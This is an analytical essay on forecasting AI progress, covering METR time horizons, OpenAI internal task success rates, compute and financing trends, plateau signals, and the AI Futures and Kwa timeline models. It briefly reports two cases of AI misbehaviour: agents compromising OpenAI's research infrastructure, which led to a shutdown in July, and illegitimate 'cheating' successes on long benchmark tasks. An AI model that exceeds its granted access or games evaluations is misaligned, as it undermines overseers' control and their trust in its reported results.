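OpenAI's November summary gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which allow a rough check of the benchmark trend. The check fits METR's S-curve to the two rates for March and the two for October, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours). The result depends heavily on whether each month gets its own slope or both share one.

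| Horizon | Slopes | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Separate | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | Separate | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | Shared | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80% | Shared | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

Every number in the table comes from the same four success rates, but the trend depends on the choice of slopes. The 80% horizon hardly moves in seven months with separate slopes, which looks like Naam's result, but it grows fourfold with a shared slope and keeps pace with the benchmarks.

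The difference arises because agents' odds of success improved slightly more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the October curve flatter. A flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length, and that cancels most of the gain. The 80% figures are also extrapolated from tasks of at least two hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Success rates on shorter tasks would make these estimates more precise, and Naam works from OpenAI's monthly charts, which contain more than these four numbers. The table therefore doesn't refute him, but it does show that slow growth at 80% is compatible with much faster growth at 50%.

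On METR's tasks, a shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did. A shared slope may not suit OpenAI's tasks, because a persistent share of broken or ambiguous requests would limit success on short tasks even as agents improved. In that case, the flat 80% horizon would mostly reflect the flawed requests.

iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. At five points per doubling, that is a doubling time of about 3.7 months. If real work starts 33-fold behind the benchmark and has a doubling time of 5 months, it would slowly fall further behind. It would reach today's benchmark level in 25 months, compared with 18 at the benchmark's pace, and the gap would widen to about 60-fold in a year. With a doubling time of 19 months, real work would take eight years to reach today's benchmark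 level, and the gap would pass 200-fold within a year.

Naam's comparison covers only four months, from June to October. At the benchmark pace, the 80% horizon should slightly more than double in that time. With a slope of 0.66, tasks on which agents succeeded 80% of the time in June should have a success rate of about 87% in October. The evidence for a widening gap at 80% reliability therefore depends on whether success rates on those tasks rose by about seven percentage points. A modest change in what researchers ask for could hide or produce a rise of that size.

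Their requests did change. From May to October, agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. People tend to hand over the most suitable tasks first, so an increase this large probably included tasks they would earlier have done themselves. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes the same change among users of Codex, the company's coding agent. As Codex improved, users moved from short exchanges to longer and harder tasks, and by May 2026 more than 70% had asked it for something that would take a person over an hour.

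Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect. A three-hour task might have meant writing a script to a clear specification in March and finding out why an experiment gave odd results in October. If tasks of the same length became harder in this way, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise in success may also come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, monitoring and technical help had grown notably, and agents succeed most often at these jobs. For example, if agents split their tasks evenly between monitoring runs, where they succeed 79% of the time, and writing serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time, their overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise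 to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

On 20 July, also within Naam's window, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought the service back with significant restrictions, and teams had to rework how they ran their experiments. These changes alone may have made agents fail more often for a while, though OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of the effect.

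I don't think these data establish a widening gap, but they don't rule one out. The simplest interpretation is that agents became much better at unassisted research tasks of two to eight hours between March and October, at a pace between the benchmark trend and a moderately slower one. Naam's evidence more strongly supports the claim that reliability on short tasks lags. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to leave agents unsupervised, because a ten-step process succeeds only 11% of the time if each step succeeds 80% of the time.

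Agents can also be very useful even if they often fail without help. In its survey, OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A researcher can start four agents on four problems, throw away two of the results and still get more done, if the bad ones are quick to spot.

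### Work that depends on judgement

Choosing which experiment to run is harder to score than running it, and a benchmark trend is most likely to mislead about that choice. Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tests that Kinniment and colleagues added in November. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

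The models were still improving. On evaluation design, METR placed recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful to METR. For example, it could be coherent and workable but not measure anything METR wanted to know.

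The size of the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is also unknown. The step could reflect a year of steady progress or a sudden jump in the last two months. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

A trial from August 2026 went further and gave agents whole research questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a Princeton-based team worked with the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers. Agents got the papers' main questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original authors then reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both.

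The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. The human reviewers later raised many of the same problems. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

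These failures look different from running out of skill on a long task. The agents had time and money left and had been told what was wrong, but they didn't use those resources or the feedback to find a better approach. A longer time horizon on tasks with a fixed goal might not help much with that. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The trial also gives a result for only one date.

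OpenAI has asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its models came from, and their answers give a little evidence of change over time. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Another had the main idea but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

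That may be the start of a trend or only a difference between two projects. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Up to August, though, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents produced at OpenAI, so there was little record to measure progress from.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, covers work well outside AI research. Agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, completed 16.1%.

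A sixfold rise in about eight months can come from steady improvement rather than acceleration. For example, an agent's odds of success might grow by a constant factor of 2.7 every four months.

| Months since the start | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 6.5% |
| 8 | 16% |
| 12 | 34% |
| 16 | 58% |

Each four-month gain is larger than the last until the score nears 50%, even though the underlying improvement is steady. Two scores aren't enough to distinguish this from a real speed-up. The index does show that fast improvement extends beyond code and mathematics, and that agents still fail most of the projects.

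### Where the record is long enough

To detect an acceleration, you need to compare two growth rates, which takes at least three measurements on the same scale. Programming and mathematics have enough measurements, and Epoch AI found faster progress in both after reasoning models appeared. Developers have targeted both areas. Outside well-specified tasks like these, no series of measurements is long and consistent enough to show whether the pace has changed.

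| Work | Record so far | Evidence on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified programming and mathematics | Several years | Faster since 2024 |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 2 to 8 hours | March to October 2026, with a changing mix of tasks | Rapid improvement, with no comparable earlier rate |
| Google's internal tasks | One period | None |
| Freelance projects | About eight months between the two scores given here | Rapid improvement from a low level |
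| Designing evaluations | Two rough grades a year apart | Improvement of unknown size |
| Open-ended research | One trial | None |

OpenAI's series could be the first of these to fill the gap. OpenAI could use success rates from the start, middle and end of a year to compare the gain in the first half with the gain in the second. With the minimum of 50 sessions for each rate, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points, which is far too large to detect a change of pace. With 1,000 sessions for each rate, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large change.

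More sessions won't remove the effect of changing requests, however. OpenAI could store a sample of real tasks, with the code and data as they were at the time of each request, and have each new model attempt the same sample. It could also run its older models on the sample, which would immediately give it a record going back further than March.

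## Looking for signs of a plateau

A chart of AI progress can go flat because the test has no harder questions left, because no company has released a strong model lately, or because models are improving more slowly. Only the last is a change in the phase of progress, but all three can look the same for a few months.

### Telling a slowdown from its lookalikes

Near the top of a benchmark, one percentage point can represent as much progress as five points lower down. Going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles a model's odds of a right answer, from 9:1 to 19:1, and so does going from 98% to 99%. Plotting odds instead of percentages corrects for this until scores approach the limit set by faulty questions. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, so the curve flattens there on either scale.

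A harder test can reveal progress that an easier one no longer measures. A chart based on METR's older tasks would have flattened in 2026, but the longer tasks in TH2 showed that agents were still improving.

Pauses are harder to judge because release dates are irregular. Between GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, a new ECI record came every 41 days on average. If records arrived at random at that rate, about 5% of gaps would last more than four months. There are about nine gaps in a year, so more than one year in three would include a gap that long even if the underlying pace stayed the same.

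The next strong model's score is therefore more informative than how long the model takes to appear. The score should be on the old trend line after a pause but below it after a slowdown, in which case later models should fall further below the line.

| Cause of the flat line | Harder tests | The next strong models | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated benchmark | Still separate new models from old ones | Tie on the old test, pull ahead on a harder one | Bunch together near the same top score |
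| Pause between releases | Have no new model to measure | Land on the old trend line | May still be setting records |
| Real slowdown | Also show shrinking gains | Fall further and further below the line | Mostly fall behind their own earlier pace |

If the ECI's growth slowed from 14 points a year to 7, the best models would fall behind the old trend line by a little over half a point a month. The models Epoch AI based its forecast on all stayed within 2.2 points of the line, so the shortfall would start to stand out after about four months. In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was well above the line.

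### Chips, running capacity and prices

Companies buy chips months before they finish training a model on them, so a slowdown in inputs could give early warning of a slowdown in scores. Growth in chip sales has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence for that isn't statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July 2026.

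Growth in chip sales slowed at about the time that models began improving faster. Delay may explain part of this, since companies needed time to install the chips they bought in 2023 and train models on them. But by late 2026 sales had been growing at the lower rate for almost three years, and METR's time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months.

The total stock of chips reacts more slowly than sales. Epoch AI finds that installed computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. When sales grow at a steady rate, the installed total eventually grows at that rate too, so its growth should slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

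The leading laboratories have so far grown faster than the world's total AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. They can keep this up only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If a company had a tenth of all AI computing power and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need all of it within five years.

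Spending also overstates the growth in computing power when prices rise. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Dwarkesh reports that short-term rental prices had risen by more than 40% since February. If prices rise by 40%, four times the money buys about 2.9 times the computing power. Long-term contracts protect companies from some of the increase, but he notes that Google was paying SpaceX about twice the short-term price for chips in a large, secure cluster.

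Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. An agent with a long history needs a lot of memory and fast connections between chips, which ordinary measures of chip speed don't account for. *Data Insights* from Epoch AI uses an index that estimates how many such agents a chip can serve at once. It reports that this capacity, across all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power.

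That pace will probably fall. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives two of Epoch AI's reasons. First, chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew by a larger factor. Second, Nvidia's recent change of chip design raised agent capacity by an unusual amount. A GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, but the coming Rubin chip should have only about 2.2 times that of the GB300. These capacities are calculated, and in a test with one real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half its calculated capacity.

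Prices show no plateau. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

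The price of achieving a given benchmark score falls fastest just after models first reach it, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 4.7-fold a year. A chart that tracks one old score will therefore show the decline slowing, even if each new level of ability gets cheaper on the same schedule as the last. The rate also depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder set.

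### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how the time horizon depends on computing power. Becker works at METR. In their model, the horizon $h$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the quality of the algorithms $A$. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute $E$:

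$$h = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\beta$ makes ideas harder to find as algorithms get better, so a company has to keep increasing its experiments to improve algorithms at a constant percentage rate. If $E$ grows at a steady rate $g$, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $(\lambda/\beta)g$. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the improvement of algorithms.

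From 2019 to 2025, both horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues show that, given their model, this makes the two growth rates proportional:

$$\text{growth rate of } h = c \times \text{growth rate of research compute}$$

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth, and the doubling time doubles.

They checked one part of this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family used nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line. The slope was similar in both families, at about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, and two families are a small sample.

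The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks that take people a month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because agents have further to go when the slowdown starts. If the growth rate halves when an agent is $n$ doublings short of a goal, reaching the goal takes an extra $nD$ months, where $D$ is the old doubling time. An 80% horizon that is a tenth of the 50% horizon is 3.3 doublings behind, so if the old doubling time is seven months, the delay is 23 months longer.

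Adding human researchers to the model changes their results only slightly. When compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data has a much larger effect. If it is real, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

Agents have since reached a time horizon of about a working week, much earlier than in either version. Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5 puts that milestone between August 2027 and January 2028, depending on which of METR's two estimates for GPT-5 is used. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

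The early arrival is consistent with the link to compute, but it implies a larger constant, $c$. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates imply that $c$ is about 0.9. If horizons grow tenfold a year while a laboratory's compute grows threefold, $c$ would be about 2.1. Something either made each unit of extra compute contribute more than twice as much or added to progress without more compute.

The model leaves out AI's help with research. It assumes that compute, not labour, limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If automated researchers do speed up that search, a compute slowdown might slow progress less than the model predicts. But these researchers run on the same chips, so a shortage would also limit how many a company could use.

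### Was reinforcement learning a temporary boost?

The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, made after METR's January 2026 update, depends on how long companies could keep scaling up reinforcement learning, which started at a tiny share of training compute.

For example, a company might start by using 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, then multiply that amount by ten every six months while its total compute triples each year.

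| Months | Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 6 | 10 | 173 | 6% |
| 12 | 100 | 300 | 33% |
| 16 | about 430 | about 430 | 100% |

For 16 months, reinforcement learning grows 100-fold a year. After that it can grow only threefold a year, even if the company gives up every other kind of training. Agents keep the abilities they have gained, but the source of their faster progress is gone. After two years, horizons that doubled every 3.5 months would still be about ten times as long as horizons that doubled every seven months.

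Under the forecast, the doubling time would start to lengthen in 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. So far this hasn't happened. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. If the doubling time had immediately returned to seven months, the best models would have reached about 14 hours by September 2026. Results on METR's newer tasks suggest they reached about 40 hours. Changing the task set could explain some of the difference, but the last change raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by only 55%. Progress on the ECI sped up slightly during the year.

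The mechanism may still be right, because better pre-training could have hidden a decline in reinforcement learning's contribution. OpenAI's loss curve shows pre-training improving quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, after almost three years with little change. The forecast also has all of 2027 left to run.

Companies' use of agents in their own research could produce a similar temporary boost. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If these agents used 1% of a company's compute, and their use kept doubling monthly while the company's total compute tripled each year, they would take up all of it in under eight months. Growth this fast has to slow soon. Whether progress also slows depends on how much of the benefit comes from running more agents rather than better ones.

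### Are longer horizons just more expensive?

An agent can also do longer tasks because its user pays for more computing. Ord points out that METR's trend could be misleading if the cost of running agents grows faster than their time horizons. Part of the progress would then come from higher spending, and agents would be getting less competitive with people.

Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $20 and a person charges $150 for the same task. If a year later the best agent does a ten-hour task for $200, it still costs 13% of the $1,500 a person would charge. If it costs $2,000 instead, it is more expensive than the person, even though its time horizon has grown just as much.

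Falling prices limit how long such costs matter. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the $2,000 task would cost about $150 a year later. However, Roodman and Bye measured that rate on exam questions and games, not agents' work. One reader replied that finished work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, so its cost probably falls much more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies make losses, so some of the price cuts may be subsidies.

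In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that takes cost into account, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the person would on a larger one.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 records. METR asked two of the most active contributors how long six of their records had taken. Their answers totaled about 140 hours, for a combined improvement of 9.8%. After adding estimates by an AI judge, METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

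METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and five days to improve on a record from March 2026. It reran their solutions many times to separate real gains from lucky timings.

| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

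The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". Others were tricks that would work only for this exact target.

Even the highest horizon is small next to the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates has gone into the contest. Running an agent ten times as long, or running ten copies of it, would not close the gap. The newer agents gained about the same amount from each doubling of their budget, so they improved about as much between $5,000 and $10,000 as between $1,000 and $2,000. People's gains, by contrast, stayed roughly proportional to the hours they put in. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and run out of them.

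The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% speed-up costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The difference between generations is more reliable. Older models stopped making progress after spending very little, while newer ones could keep making progress with thousands of dollars. This improvement in ability also gives users a reason to spend more.

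The experiment covers one problem and did not include the Claude Fable models. It also doesn't show how METR's time horizons would have grown at a fixed cost per task. That would require measuring each model's horizon at several budgets. Until someone publishes those measurements, higher spending remains a possible explanation for part of the trend.

### Two earlier plateau calls

In November 2024, news reports said that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Many commentators concluded that making models larger had stopped working and that AI progress was about to level off.

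OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was better than GPT-4o, but o3 gained more than twice as much on Anthropic's index with almost no improvement in pre-training. On Epoch AI's ECI, reasoning models rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 147.1 for o3 in April 2025, or about 18 points a year. The reports may have been right that larger models were giving disappointing returns, but it was a mistake to treat pre-training as the only source of progress two months after OpenAI had released its first reasoning models.

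The claim of a plateau that followed GPT-5's release in August 2025 was based on a disappointing product. People expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as earlier numbered versions had improved on their predecessors, but it seemed only a little better than o3, which was less than four months old. GPT-5's time horizon was about 1.8 times as long as o3's, which is a doubling time of about four and a half months. It was also about 60 times as long as GPT-4's, but OpenAI had already released much of that progress in models with other names.

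GPT-5 may not have been a test of larger training runs either. A commenter on *tdko's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, guessed from its price and speed that it was about the size of GPT-4.1 and had been trained with less than the record amount of compute. Within six months of GPT-5's release, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The sigmoid forecast of early 2026 also did poorly.

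Progress did slow in the year after GPT-4. Someone who pointed this out in April 2024 would have been right, but the slowdown didn't continue over the next two years. These failed predictions of a plateau are therefore a reason to ask for better evidence, such as weaker-than-expected results from several companies on tests where scores could still rise. They don't show that growth will continue.

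### When money or caution sets the pace

The next slowdown might come from a shortage of computing power rather than from limits on what models can learn. Getting enough computing power was companies' main problem in spring 2026. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* describes Anthropic restricting use of its models at busy times, and cites a count of $156 billion of American data-centre projects that local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed in 2025.

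By autumn the worry had shifted to financing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. In August, Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic's building plans to argue in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In October, Hoffman (2026) described growing fear among lenders in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*.

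Anthropic's revenue offers evidence for both views. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, citing Bloomberg. That was less than 50% above the previous quarter, after revenue had more than doubled earlier in the year. Growth of 50% a quarter would still multiply revenue about fivefold in a year. Analysts attributed the slowdown to weaker demand from businesses and a price war with OpenAI, and a price war can slow revenue growth while the models keep improving.

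Anthropic's computing costs have also fallen relative to its revenue. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $4.6 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, or about 60% of revenue.

According to a draft prospectus described by Reuters and relayed by Инк, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over about ten years, and must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. The fixed part averages about $41 billion a year, close to what Anthropic spends now. The contracts make a sudden drop in its computing power unlikely, but they would become a heavy burden if revenue fell.

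If lenders did pull back, this would affect the models only after companies had finished the data centres already under construction. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a fall in compute growth from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time of horizons from 3.6 months to 7.2. A curve fitted to today's scores can't predict such a fall. METR's search for bottlenecks at Anthropic found no significant limit for the next year, but that doesn't rule one out in 2028.

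Companies could also slow down on purpose, for example by agreeing on limits like those OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) explains that a company is unlikely to do this alone because it would lose customers and researchers to rivals who carried on, and would still owe payments on chips and data centres. When the article appeared in June, investors were seeking about $35 billion of debt to supply Anthropic with computing power, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for governments to be able to block dangerous systems.

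A deliberate slowdown would look different from a financial one in the data on inputs. When money runs short, chip orders fall before scores flatten. In a deliberate slowdown, scores can flatten while computing capacity keeps growing, because companies can use the chips to serve customers instead. If companies only delay releases, scores flatten for public models but not for internal ones. If they pause large training runs for a year while capacity triples, they could restart with three times the computing power, and scores might then jump.

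## Turning the evidence into a forecast, and why forecasters disagree

In 2026, forecasters working from much the same data predicted that AI research would be automated as early as 2027 or as late as the 2030s. They disagree partly about what AI can do today, but mostly about how to turn today's measurements into a date.

### Extending the time horizon

The simplest forecast extends the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000, so the horizon would have to double 2.1 times to reach one-month tasks and 5.6 times to reach one-year tasks.

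| Doubling time | One-month task | One-year task |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | November 2027 | End of 2029 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | August 2028 |
| 3.6 months (METR's latest) | April 2027 | May 2028 |

Errors in the starting point have little effect on these dates. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, each date would be one doubling time later. Undetected cheating could cause an error of roughly that size. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) cites a review that rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours in METR's older set. If 16% of GPT-6 Astra's successes on 40-hour tasks were also illegitimate and METR had missed this, the real success rate on those tasks would be 42%. Assuming the slope METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon would then be about 23 hours, and the dates in the bottom row would be about three months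 later.

Errors in the slope affect the forecast more, and their effect grows the further ahead the forecast extends. Metavert gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. The forecast date for the one-year task is April 2028 with a doubling time of 104 days and February 2029 with 158.

The forecast also depends on the required success rate. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Anthropic's models, agents reach a given task length at 80% reliability 3.3 doublings after they reach it at 50%. That moves the forecast date for one-year tasks to May 2029 on the fastest trend and to late 2031 on the slowest.

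### When each doubling is shorter than the last

One reason to expect the line to bend upward at these lengths is that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones, as Ajeya Cotra of METR points out in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Several people can share a month-long software project but can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, and almost any project that takes years of work needs splitting up anyway. If agents can reliably do 80-hour pieces, some agents could manage a project while others do the pieces, and the project's total length might no longer matter.

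Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But it could work for many software projects, because agents can do far more documentation and tracking than people would put up with. In that case, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks would take less improvement than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, and the doubling time would shrink.

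Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)^2 + \dots = 40\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n}) \text{ months}$$

However large $n$ gets, the total never passes 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit before January 2030.

| 50% horizon | Months from September 2026, steady 4-month doublings | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
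|---|---|---|
| One working month | 8 | 8 |
| One working year | 23 | 18 |
| 100 working years | 49 | 29 |
| A million working years | 102 | 37 |
| Infinite | Never | 40 |

The formula's first rows are reasonable, but the date in the last row is almost meaningless because it depends so heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the one before, which nobody can measure well. If each doubling were 5% shorter instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months. If each were 15% shorter, it would become infinite after 27 months. Going from 5% to 15% moves the date for the one-year task only from 20 months to 16.

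An infinite horizon also doesn't have to mean infinite ability. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to a chance of about 1.7% an hour. If that chance falls in a straight line to zero over 40 months, the horizon is 80 hours after 20 months, 1,600 hours after 39 and infinite after 40, even though the chance falls no more in the last month than in any other. The agent has then stopped making fatal mistakes on this kind of task, but it may still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

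More data wouldn't settle whether a real curve is heading for infinity at a finite date. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would still be finite at every date, even though its growth looks explosive. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, since friction usually turns such a curve into an S-shape long before it becomes vertical. They add that the margins of error on hyperbolic curves widen so fast that a median date may be little use for decisions.

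### Models with feedback

Some forecasters model the process that would produce the curve instead of choosing a curve directly. In these models, AI does more of the research as it improves, which speeds up further improvement. The most detailed public version is the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters and comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. In the model's first phase, AI takes over coding, and in a later phase it surpasses people in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try.

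The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would take over coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe two "huge weaknesses" in this approach. First, it is unclear what time horizon an agent needs to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. Second, people disagree strongly about how far the trend in horizons bends upward as models improve. In August the group therefore moved towards coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They extrapolate uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. If uplift were 2 now and uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, uplift would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten and 9 after fifteen.

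Thomas Kwa had objected to the time horizon in February. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he noted that the single parameter for how much the trend bends could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. His own model leaves time horizons out and has eight parameters. Its core is two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

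Here $S$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $C$ is computing power, $L$ is the number of human researchers and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so once AI does half of all research tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human attention. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and $\beta$ makes each improvement harder to find than the last. $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly AI becomes able to do the rest as effective compute grows.

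Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Algorithms were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. In the middle of that range, raising the share from a third to 99% would take about 3.5 million times as much, or about six years of growth at that rate.

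That simple sum gives the end of 2031, close to the full model's median in 2032. Feedback therefore produces surprisingly little net speedup in a typical run, because it is roughly offset by ideas getting harder to find and by the slower growth in computing power that Kwa assumes from 2029.

Kwa's model can't produce an explosion from software alone, because without more computing power the percentage growth of software would always slow down. When AI does nearly all the tasks, doubling $S$ multiplies the labour term by about $2^{\alpha v}$, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides the rate of progress by $2^{\beta}$. Within Kwa's ranges, $\alpha v$ is at most about 0.23 and $\beta$ is at least 0.3, so the slowdown always outweighs the gain.

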